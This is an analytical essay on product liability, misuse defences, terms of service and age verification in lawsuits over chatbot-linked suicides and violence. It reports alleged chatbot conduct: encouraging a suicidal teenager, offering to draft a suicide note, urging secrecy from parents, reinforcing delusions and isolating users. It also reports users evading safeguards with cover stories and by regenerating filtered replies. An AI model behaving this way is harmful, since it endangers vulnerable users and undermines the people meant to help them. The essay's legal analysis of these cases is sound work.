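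Under product liability law, misuse is a defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair maker has to allow for that even if the label says the chair is only for sitting on, but doesn't have to allow for someone riding it down a ski slope. The foreseeability requirement is presumably why OpenAI included "unforeseeable use" in its description of what Adam did.

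But a company that bans the use of its product for suicide has thought of that possibility, and one that bans users from getting round its safeguards probably expects some to try. OpenAI could argue more narrowly that it did not foresee how persistently a 16-year-old would disguise his purpose, but courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not each step that led to it. Adam's rule-breaking is better evidence that he was partly at fault than that his conduct was unforeseeable.

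### More than 100 referrals to help

OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025). The company can use these referrals to argue both that it took reasonable care and that Adam ignored good advice.

Adam's parents accept that ChatGPT gave him the suicide hotline number several times. They say that he easily got past the warnings by giving innocent reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character". Edelson alleges that in Adam's last hours ChatGPT gave him a pep talk and then offered to write a suicide note, and says OpenAI has no explanation for those hours.

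Warnings are a weaker defence to a claim of design defect than to a claim of negligence. A maker generally can't rely on a warning label if it could reasonably have removed the danger. A table saw without a blade guard may be defective even if it carries warning labels. The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that could have served as a safeguard, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say OpenAI used it to block people seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

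OpenAI could reply that refusing someone song lyrics does no harm, whereas cutting off a suicidal person may leave him with nobody to talk to. A jury would have to weigh that risk against the danger of letting the conversation continue. It would also have to consider less drastic measures, such as the safety notifications that OpenAI now sends to parents.

The referrals also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because software that recommends crisis services 100 times has detected signs of a crisis, even if no employee read the messages.

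### Adam's earlier mental health

According to OpenAI, Adam said he had shown "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" for several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him. OpenAI argued that anyone who read the whole chat history would see that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

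Edelson replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". He also alleges that ChatGPT advised Adam against telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If so, ChatGPT helped hide his distress from some of the people OpenAI may now want to blame for missing it.

Adam's years of suicidal thoughts make it more plausible that he would have died when he did without ChatGPT, in which case ChatGPT did not cause his death. But under a long-standing legal rule, defendants must take their victims as they find them. A careless cyclist who knocks down a man with brittle bones has to pay for his broken hip, even if most people would only have been bruised. Other families argued similarly in the motion that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order, saying that ChatGPT can worsen existing mental illness as well as contribute to new illness. If they are right, Adam's history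 defeats his parents' claim only if ChatGPT made no real difference.

OpenAI can describe this history because Adam typed it into ChatGPT. The messages that support its account of the causes therefore also show how much information its systems had about him. If his distress was obvious to the people around him, it should have been at least as obvious from months of messages about suicide.

### Section 230

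Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else provided. So a person libelled in a Facebook post can sue the author but usually not Facebook. OpenAI argued that Section 230 bars the Raines' claims. If a court agreed, the case could end without anyone deciding how freely Adam had acted or how much care OpenAI had taken.

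Families suing AI companies usually reply that their complaint is about the company's own design, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. Courts have treated design claims separately in recent social media cases. According to Mondaq, Section 230 still bars claims that treat a platform as the publisher of other people's posts, but not claims about its own design choices or failure to warn.

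Families can also argue that ChatGPT generated the replies itself. OpenAI could respond that the model learned from other people's writing and was answering Adam's prompts, but a ghostwriter who has read widely and follows a client's instructions still writes the book. National Law Review called the Section 230 defence highly unlikely to succeed, while NBC News described the law's application to AI as uncertain.

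A family that defeats a Section 230 defence still has to meet the requirements of product liability law. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that the betting company DraftKings had caused addiction through the design of its platform, because New York law required a physical injury. A bereaved family could meet that requirement, but someone who had lived through months of delusion without bodily harm might not.

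### How far a court filing shows what a company believes

Lawyers have a duty to defend their clients, and a defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer may lose the right to raise it later. So lawyers tend to list every defence the facts might support, including some that are hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote on the day of its filing that, as a defendant, it was "required to respond to the specific and serious allegations in the lawsuit". Its answer is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone at the company thinks a 16-year-old was to blame for his own death. The Raines' complaint is also advocacy.

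Still, a client can tell its lawyers not to make a particular argument. OpenAI could have disputed the cause of Adam's death without adding that he had broken its rules, although it would have given up a possible defence.

What employees wrote before the suit would be better evidence of the company's beliefs, as the tobacco companies' internal documents were. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, but one OpenAI developer has called the model "insufficiently aligned". One developer's remark does not establish the company's view either, but the testing records could show which description was more accurate.

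The public may eventually be able to check some of the competing claims about Adam's conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

### Reducing the damages or ending the claim

Comparative fault divides damages according to each party's share of the blame. If a jury values a family's loss at $10 million and finds the user 30% at fault, the company owes $7 million. The company owes nothing if the user's act instead counts as an intervening cause, which is a later act that breaks the legal link between the company's conduct and the harm.

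| Finding about the user | What the company owes |
|---|---|
| Not at fault | $10 million |
| 30% at fault | $7 million |
| 60% at fault, in a state with no cut-off, such as California | $4 million |
| 60% at fault, in a state that bars claims by anyone mostly to blame | Nothing |
| The user's act was an intervening cause | Nothing |

A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to argue for an intervening cause, with comparative fault as a fallback. OpenAI's answer allows both arguments because it attributes the harm to Adam's misuse "in whole or in part".

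A user can be at fault without breaking the causal link. A driver who speeds into a wall is at fault, but the carmaker may still have to pay for injuries that a working airbag would have prevented. Age also affects fault, because courts generally compare a child's conduct with that of a careful child of the same age and experience. A jury would therefore not hold Adam to an adult's standard.

OpenAI's reference to the "failure of others" could also reduce the damages. In California a defendant generally pays for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a son's companionship, only in proportion to its own fault. If a jury decided that relatives or friends had carelessly ignored Adam's distress, OpenAI might owe less even if the jury did not blame Adam at all.

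Assumption of risk can defeat a claim or reduce it. A footballer hurt by an ordinary tackle usually gets nothing, because the danger is part of the game and the other players had no duty to remove it. But if the defendant had a duty to prevent the danger, California courts generally treat the injured person's decision to face it as comparative fault.

Both versions are hard to apply to someone who did not know of the danger. Mathias Habib died by suicide in April 2026, aged 15. His father, Charbel, who is suing OpenAI over his death, said that Mathias would have left ChatGPT alone if he had known it was risky. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Mathias had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023 and that his family had never worried about it. He died months after OpenAI published its estimates of how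 many users show signs of suicidal planning, so OpenAI would find it harder to call his death unforeseeable than Adam's.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, reasoning that when a person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, the result is his own doing and earlier events are only background. The rule protects many people who deserve protection. Without it, a teacher who unfairly failed a student, or a woman who left her husband, could be sued over a death they neither wanted nor expected.

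If the person did not act freely, this reasoning no longer applies. Courts make exceptions to the rule, which vary from state to state, in cases where:

- the defendant caused a mental illness or an impulse that the person could not control
- the defendant had charge of the person, as a jail or a psychiatric hospital does, and had reason to know of the danger
- the defendant deliberately caused severe distress that led to the suicide
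- suicide was the very danger that made the defendant's conduct careless

The exception for mental illness fits the claims of families who say that a chatbot created or deepened a delusion, but they need evidence that this happened to their relative. The exception for jails and hospitals is harder to use, because OpenAI does not have charge of its users. In 1988 the California Supreme Court declined to impose a duty to prevent suicide on church counsellors who had advised a young man before he died. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot company resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does. The families can answer that they are suing over replies that made things worse, not over a failure to rescue.

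In the coordinated cases, the families of Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti allege violations of a California criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also allege manslaughter, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. They use these laws to argue negligence, because a court may presume that someone was careless if they broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. If a judge accepted this argument, it would be strange to treat the suicide as an independent later event, since the law is meant to prevent suicide. The families' difficulty is proving that any aid or encouragement was deliberate. Nobody has shown that OpenAI wanted these people to die, and it is doubtful whether a language model can intend anything in the sense that criminal law requires.

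Feinberg's presumption that a wish to die is nonvoluntary would reverse the traditional rule by requiring OpenAI to prove that the user had acted freely before it could treat his death as an intervening cause. That would be very hard if the transcript contained weeks of encouragement from ChatGPT.

Sam Nelson's parents cite a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously, CNA reports. As CNA describes it, the law does not stop a company from blaming the user.

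### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, was an early test of how courts would treat these arguments. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to dismiss its claims of design defect and failure to warn. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy.

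Character.AI argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots write. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, according to National Law Review. She left open the possibility that a fuller argument would show that it was.

Accounts of the ruling differ on whether the judge decided the chatbot was a product. National Law Review reports that she treated it as one because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features, while Mondaq reports that the question remained open. Both could be right if she treated the chatbot as a product solely so that those claims could go forward.

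Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project also stressed that Conway had kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case. Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the product's harms. Her reasoning resembles Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, in which someone who knowingly helps another do wrong can also be at fault.

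The parties had settled by late January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether his own act broke the causal link.

### When the victim is somebody else

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his is suing in federal court. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

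OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the case brought on Soelberg's behalf, citing the state suit. Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that ChatGPT might have encouraged harm to others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, so a decision in one case might not settle the other. He did not decide whether either claim was sound.

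According to the complaints, Adams was only the subject of her son's conversations with ChatGPT, so in the suit for her, OpenAI has no obvious way to argue that the victim accepted a risk or misused the product. It can still argue that her son's crime was an intervening cause. OpenAI has a stronger basis for arguing choice in the suit for Soelberg, since he used ChatGPT himself and committed the killing. But his estate can reply that he believed his mother was about to kill him, and so was not acting with knowledge of the facts.

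OpenAI has made a similar argument about third-party crime in suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The family of a man who died there alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Curley (2026) in Law360, a legal news service.

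According to Field (2026), OpenAI asked the court in October to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. The plaintiffs amended their claims. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported that OpenAI moved to dismiss the amended suits in November, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims.

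A deliberate crime usually breaks the causal link unless the defendant had reason to expect it. A shop that sells a kitchen knife is not liable for a stabbing, but it may be if the customer has just named the person he means to stab. Much therefore depends on what the gunman typed. If he asked ordinary questions whose answers he could have found in any library, OpenAI's argument about factual information is good, but it would not cover replies that encouraged him.

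OpenAI's claim that it could not have known what a user intended is more believable when a man asks neutral questions than when a teenager writes that he wants to die. But the company tells the public that its safeguards can identify distress and handle harmful requests safely. The better those safeguards are at detecting a user's intentions, the less readily a court will accept that nobody could have recognised a planned attack.

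### The coordinated California cases

In November 2025, relatives of people who died and several surviving users asked for one judge to handle eight suits against OpenAI in California. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of Adams's estate, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted it on 3 February 2026 for what had become 12 cases, now proceeding No. 5431. He stayed all of them and barred further challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over, so the Raines, who had sued months before the others, had to wait with them.

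The proceeding then went to Judge Ethan Schulman. In August he approved four co-lead counsel, one liaison and a six-member steering committee to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By then the defendants included Microsoft. The San Francisco Focal put the number of coordinated suits at 33 on 1 December. There appears to have been no verdict, trial date or ruling on a demurrer (a defendant's argument that a complaint has no basis in law even if everything in it is true) by that date.

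A single judge can decide questions the cases share, such as whether GPT-4o had a design defect. Coordinating the cases helps less with arguments about the user's choice. Adam Raine's use of invented reasons doesn't show whether Zane Shamblin, an adult, acted freely, so a court would have to examine each person's conversations separately.

One shared question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI describes it in the California proceeding as a "software based service", and strict product liability does not apply to services. National Law Review predicts that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would settle the matter. That seems too strong, because the Raines and many of the other plaintiffs also allege negligence, which applies to services too. But they would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which is harder than proving that ChatGPT was defective.

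## What disclaimers and terms of service can transfer

OpenAI relied on terms that people accept by using ChatGPT when it argued that Adam Raine had broken its rules. Such terms usually combine a notice about the chatbot's limits, a ban on certain uses, a limit on what the company will pay, and a clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The notice can change what a user knows before she acts, while the arbitration clause only changes where she or her family can bring a claim afterwards.

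OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026. Character.AI's terms date from August 2025, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Some of the Character.AI wording below comes from earlier versions, which appear in papers that a Texas mother, A.F. (2025), attached to her *Testimony of A.F* before a US Senate subcommittee.

| Device | OpenAI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
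| Notice | Users should not treat answers "as a substitute for professional advice" | "Treat everything it says as fiction" |
| Ban | No "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" | No content that "glorifies self-harm" |
| Limit on liability | $100, or the user's payments over the previous 12 months if they come to more | $100, according to A.F. |
| Arbitration | "final and binding arbitration", unless the user opts out within 30 days | "binding individual arbitration" |

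### Notices that few people read

A clear notice of a specific danger helps a company in court because it supports the argument that the user knew the risk and took it. OpenAI has users agree that "any use of outputs from our service is at your sole risk", and NBC News reported that the company cited similar wording in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. But this sentence doesn't name a danger. A user who reads it learns that OpenAI does not want to pay for harm, not that safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

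Most people will not read the terms of service. In *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a made-up social network. The terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed the trick clauses. The experiment predates ChatGPT, but few people are likely to read a chatbot's terms more carefully.

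Courts often enforce terms that users haven't read. They ask whether the company displayed the terms clearly and whether the user did something to accept them, such as ticking a box. A clause can therefore bind a user who never saw it, even though it did nothing to inform her choice.

People are more likely to notice a disclaimer inside the chatbot's answer, but these disclaimers have become rare in answers about medicine. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. The share of answers that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

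The decline in disclaimers does not prove that patients are worse off. The study did not test whether disclaimers change what people do, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Users also soon stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer. Still, OpenAI keeps its notice about professional advice in its terms, where it may help the company in court but few people asking about their symptoms will read it.

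### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Character.AI displays a notice on the chat screen that users are talking to "an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", in wording recorded by ConductAtlas. The notice is much better placed there than in the terms, and it shows that the company has thought about the risk that users will mistake the chatbot for a person.

But the characters can contradict the disclaimer. An article from the news site Futurism, which A.F.'s lawyers filed with her lawsuit, describes a "virtual boyfriend" on Character.AI that offered support for people with eating disorders. When the reporter mentioned calling a helpline, the character replied that it was "the only one" who could help, and it later dismissed doctors as ignorant. A warning does little good if the rest of the product keeps undermining it. Courts have applied this reasoning to drug companies whose sales pitches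 undercut the warnings on their labels.

In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo (2026) argue that such reminders, which some laws now require, may not help people who have sought out a chatbot for company, and could hurt some of them. Many users confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them or gossip. Reminding a lonely user of this tells her nothing new, and may make her feel more alone. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base their argument on related research and did not test the reminders themselves.

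Two experiments give some support to the idea that people who know a chatbot is a program still respond to it as they would to a person. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, advice labelled as coming from an AI influenced participants as much as advice they thought a person had written. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, many people who stayed to chat with an AI companion did so out of politeness.

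Reminders are more likely to work on someone who is actually mistaken, such as a young child or an adult who believes that a conscious being is trapped in the software. But a person with a fixed delusion may dismiss the reminder as something the company forces the chatbot to write.

### Banning the people most at risk

The ban OpenAI cited against Adam Raine covers using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It does not forbid people to mention the subject, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond when they do. But someone in despair may go from describing his feelings to asking for help with a plan in one conversation, and he is unlikely to check the terms before he does.

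This ban on self-harm matters only to people in danger of harming themselves, who are the least able to keep to it. That makes it an odd way to transfer blame. A user's promise to obey it could not excuse a company's lack of safeguards.

The product also keeps answering after the user breaks the rule. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT's guardrails made it "repeatedly refuse to respond to many of Adam Raine's queries regarding self-harm", as quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, which suggests that it answered others. A user who breaks a rule and gets a helpful reply could reasonably conclude that the company is not serious about the rule.

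Under its current terms, OpenAI may suspend an account if the use could cause "risk or harm" to the user or anyone else. The terms also include a provision that "failure to enforce a provision is not a waiver" of OpenAI's right to enforce it later. This may preserve OpenAI's rights under the contract, but it doesn't explain why the company should be free to rely on a breach after a user's death if it overlooked that breach while he was alive.

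OpenAI has a good reason not to enforce the ban strictly, because closing a suicidal person's account could isolate them further. But the company then needs another way to protect people who break the ban.

The Futurism reporters found a similar gap at Character.AI while testing characters that broke its rules on child sexual abuse. When a filter cut off a reply, the service showed a warning about its guidelines but let the reporters generate new replies until one got past the filter. The company said it moderates the hundreds of thousands of characters users create every day. It removed those the reporters had flagged, though not all at once. Some will slip through at that scale. The company's rules still put the duty to comply on the user, although its own software was writing the replies.

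Bans in the terms of service also give a company grounds to remove someone who uses a chatbot to torment an ex-girlfriend, and they show the public which uses the company disapproves of. In court, a user's breach can support the misuse defence or reduce the damages.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

American courts once tended to accept that a product was not defective if it came with a clear warning and was safe for anyone who followed it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, rejected that approach in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on product liability (1998). If a maker can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it must do so rather than leave the danger in and warn about it. This is because some people will not see a warning, and others will forget it or be in too much of a hurry to follow it.

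The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel, despite a prominent label on the tyre warning never to do so. The tyre exploded and injured him. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design for the edge of the tyre was available, even though following the label would have prevented the injury.

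Warnings still matter under this rule. A maker has to warn about dangers that it can't reasonably remove and that users might not expect, such as the drowsiness that some allergy tablets cause. An injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed and would have prevented or reduced the harm, and a jury may reduce the damages if that person ignored the label.

Some chatbot errors are like that drowsiness. Any model that answers medical questions will sometimes be wrong, and a warning is a sensible response to the errors that remain after careful training. Sycophancy is more like the tyre, because OpenAI made GPT-4o less flattering within days. Long conversations are harder to classify. OpenAI could reduce that danger by ending every chat after an hour, but many users would lose something they value. The families would therefore need to propose a design that protected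 people while taking less away from users.

The evidence that people ignore notices weakens a company's claim that the user accepted a risk by accepting the terms. But it can also weaken a family's claim for failure to warn. The family generally has to show that a proper warning would have made a difference, and the company can reply that the user would have ignored that warning too. A claim about the product's design avoids this problem because a safer model protects even users who don't read warnings.

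### What a $100 limit can do

The limit on liability does not make a user safer or better informed. Under OpenAI's terms, someone who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, and a free user at most $100. The clause also rules out indirect damages.

OpenAI applies these limits only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", a large exception when someone has been hurt. California law governs both companies' terms. Its courts do not let the maker of a defective product use a contract to escape strict liability for physical injury, and they will not enforce an advance release from gross negligence. They are more willing to enforce a release from ordinary negligence, as in the gym waiver Scanlon describes. These limits could therefore matter more if courts decide that ChatGPT is a service, because strict product liability would then not apply.

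A liability limit can discourage people from suing even if no judge would enforce it. A parent who reads that the most she can recover is $100 may never call a lawyer. An automated review of Character.AI's terms (Terms.Law, 2026) also lists a release of claims and a one-year deadline for bringing them. If a court upheld the deadline, a family that needed a year to find the chat logs could lose its case for that reason alone.

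Companies have reason to cap their liability for some claims. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could not offer a free service if it had to compensate everyone who missed a train because of a wrong timetable. That argument supports limits on liability for small financial losses, but it is much weaker for deaths, which are rare and which companies are far better able to insure against than families are.

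### The arbitration dispute in the Character.AI cases

A.F. sued Character.AI in Texas in December 2024 on behalf of her autistic 17-year-old son, J.F. She alleges that the company's chatbots encouraged him to harm himself, turned him against his family and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. Another mother joined the suit on behalf of B.R., an 11-year-old girl.

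In March 2025 Character.AI asked the court to send both claims to arbitration. Its lawyers said that J.F. had ticked a box accepting the terms when he created an account in July 2023, and that B.R. had accepted them in August 2024 by pressing a button beside a notice. Under the terms, an arbitrator would decide all disputes, including any over whether the arbitration clause itself was enforceable.

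The parents replied that the company had "buried" the arbitration clause, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). But they said the defendants' "heads I win, tails you lose" strategy left them no practical choice except to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause bound their children. A.F. later told the Senate that the company had made clear she would otherwise be "stuck in appeals for years".

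Judge Roy Payne sent the claims to arbitration in April, giving his reasons orally, as MLex reported in *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). According to A.F., Character.AI then refused to take part in the arbitration she had filed. She also said the company made her son give a deposition against his doctors' advice while he was in a mental health institution.

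By 1 October one of the two families had won a partial award from the arbitrator, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). The family said the arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover its claims, and the judge let its case resume in court later that month, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). After six months, the family was back in court, with no decision yet on whether the chatbot had harmed the child.

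A.F. told the Senate that her son's supposed contract "caps Character.AI's liability at $100". In its motion, the company did not rely on that limit and asked only for arbitration. But the two clauses can reinforce each other, because a company that gets a dispute into arbitration can then ask the arbitrator to apply the limit, and courts have very little power to correct an arbitrator's mistakes.

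Arbitration can suit both sides in a subscription dispute, since it is often quicker than a lawsuit. OpenAI offers video hearings and promises not to seek its legal costs unless a claim is frivolous. But users can opt out only within 30 days of creating an account, long before most people could imagine needing a jury. Private hearings also protect a company's reputation. A.F. accused Character.AI of "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view". If the evidence stays private, the public can't learn from it how to prevent similar cases.

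### Why minors can usually disown a contract

A contract with a minor is generally voidable, meaning the minor may cancel, or "disaffirm", it while the adult party remains bound. Exceptions include contracts for necessities. The law puts the risk on the adult because children are poor judges of what they are giving up, as in Scanlon's example of the 14-year-old.

Character.AI replied that the arbitrator, not the judge, should decide whether the children had disaffirmed the contract, and that they could not cancel it while keeping its benefits. As evidence, its lawyers quoted the parents' complaint, which alleged that J.F. would return to the app "the first chance he gets". They added that someone had used B.R.'s account three weeks after she sued.

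The rule about benefits makes sense for a teenager who buys a car, refuses to pay and keeps driving it, because he can return the car. J.F. could not return his conversations, and his parents had described his longing for the app as part of the harm. Character.AI's lawyers wrote that it made no difference whether the children were addicted. If the parents are right, the company was using a symptom it had helped cause as proof that J.F. accepted its terms.

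The argument that an arbitrator should decide whether a contract binds a user has succeeded in other cases. In December 2025, a federal court in California considered a suit against Moon Active, a mobile games company, on behalf of a girl known as D.K. Her lawyers had written to the company to disaffirm "all contracts" with it, according to Mondaq's *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*. Judge Yvonne Rogers held that this challenged the contract as a whole, so an arbitrator had to resolve it (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025). A child who wants a judge to decide has to challenge the specific clause that gives the question to the arbitrator, which few parents would know to do.

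A February 2026 ruling in a privacy suit against the games platform Roblox encouraged companies further. Roblox claimed that the family had agreed to arbitrate "more than a dozen times", according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026). In *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors*, the law firm Vedder recommends the decision to companies as a guide to holding minors to arbitration agreements.

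Unlike Character.AI's terms, OpenAI's leave disputes about enforceability to the courts in San Francisco. OpenAI requires anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and it argued that Adam Raine had none. It is awkward for the company to hold him to the terms while arguing that he had no right to accept them. OpenAI could reply that it cites the terms only to show which uses it intended, whether or not they bound him. But terms cited only for that purpose can't show that Adam agreed to bear the risk.

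### What an honest disclaimer achieves

An honest disclaimer corrects a false belief when someone is about to act on it. Suppose a man with epilepsy has had no seizures for a year and asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets. The terms of use he was shown months ago included a warning not to rely on it for professional advice. A useful answer would tell him now that the tablets may be the reason he feels well, that stopping suddenly can cause dangerous seizures, and that his neurologist can advise him whether and how to reduce the dose.

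If he understands the warning and stops anyway, the decision is much more his own than it would have been without it. The company then has a good argument that he accepted the risk of a seizure. It would not have that argument if it had only reminded him that he was talking to an AI, because he already knew that.

A disclaimer may need to correct the belief that the chatbot is objective. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. If someone asks a chatbot who was right in a quarrel, a notice that it has only one side of the story and tends to agree with its users would therefore be more relevant than a notice that it isn't human. Such a notice might not work, and a company that can train the flattery out of its model should do that first.

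Even a good disclaimer covers only the danger it describes. The earlier warning told the man to consult his neurologist. If the chatbot later urged him to hide his plan from the neurologist, as Bowen Wan's parents allege ChatGPT urged her to do with her doctors, the company could not rely on that warning, because its chatbot had contradicted it.

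## What age gates and parental controls can transfer

Because the law lets minors void their contracts, a provider that wants to rely on its users' choices has to work out which users are minors. An age gate is any method of sorting users by age. In his September 2025 statement, Altman wrote that "first, we have to separate users who are under 18 from those who aren't". OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) adds that identifying minors lets the company "treat adults like adults".

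An age gate supports a provider's appeal to user choice by excluding minors, whose choices carry the least weight. The provider can then presume that the remaining users are competent adults who are entitled to take risks. That presumption fails if the gate lets minors through or if an adult is in no condition to choose.

### Three kinds of gate

The simplest age gate requires users to enter a date of birth. Before OpenAI introduced age prediction, PBS reported that anyone could open a ChatGPT account by entering a birth date that made them at least 13, and that OpenAI checked neither ages nor parental consent. Users give up almost no privacy with this kind of gate. It identifies teenagers who tell the truth but fails whenever a child lies, and a provider can't tell how often that happens without some other check.

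An identity or face check requires users to prove their age. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for these checks, and OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes the steps. A user opens the age setting in her account and follows a link to Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If she sends an ID, Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photograph with her selfie. It then gives OpenAI her date of birth or an estimate of her age. OpenAI never receives the images, which Persona deletes within seven days.

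OpenAI gives no error rates for these checks. Age estimates from a face are probably least reliable near 18, because many 17-year-olds look like 19-year-olds. An ID is better evidence, but a boy's older brother could pass the check for him. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the account has passed, so its software would not catch this later. Before they can discuss private matters freely, people must also show their face or ID to a company they may never have heard of. Altman called ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

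The third kind of gate predicts age from behaviour. OpenAI's model bases its estimate on the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she is active, her habits over time, how long the account has existed and the age she gave. The estimate can override a stated birth date. If it indicates that she may be under 18, ChatGPT moves her account into teen mode, emails her and invites her to prove her age through Persona.

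Age prediction requires no documents, but the software has to analyze every adult's habits to find the minors. An adult who objects can stop the analysis by verifying her age with Persona, though OpenAI does not offer that option on every account.

### Missed minors and misjudged adults

OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. About 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would mean 12 million minors classified as adults. Keegan gives the same percentage in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, but he relies on the same report, so his article isn't independent confirmation.

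The rate may have improved since. It is also unclear whether the 12% covers all minors or only those who gave a false age. If it includes teenagers who gave their real age, the system must have done worse with the ones it is meant to catch, those who lied.

A model of this kind typically gives each account a score, and the provider decides how high the score must be to treat the user as a minor. A lower threshold catches more teenagers, but also more adults who use the chatbot as teenagers do, such as a teacher who asks about homework every evening. The table shows this trade-off for 100 million minors and 800 million adults, a total that matches ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in February 2026. The 12% error rate comes from reporting, and the others are invented for illustration.

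| Threshold | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors | Adults as a share of teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% (5 million) | 10% (80 million) | 46% |
| Middle | 12% (12 million) | 4% (32 million) | 27% |
| High | 25% (25 million) | 1% (8 million) | 10% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one would protect 7 million more minors and misclassify 48 million more adults as minors, or about seven adults for each minor protected. The low threshold could still be the right choice, because an adult can usually correct the mistake with a selfie, while a teenager who has passed for an adult may not know it or may not want it corrected.

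OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age, which suggests a fairly low threshold for putting users in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that OpenAI put some adults in teen mode, and that they saw having to correct the mistake as an invasion of privacy. But OpenAI has a financial reason to set the threshold higher, because it shows no advertisements in teen mode and loses revenue on each adult it puts there. To misclassify both fewer adults and fewer teenagers, it would need a better age-prediction model or more information about its users, and collecting more information would further reduce their privacy.

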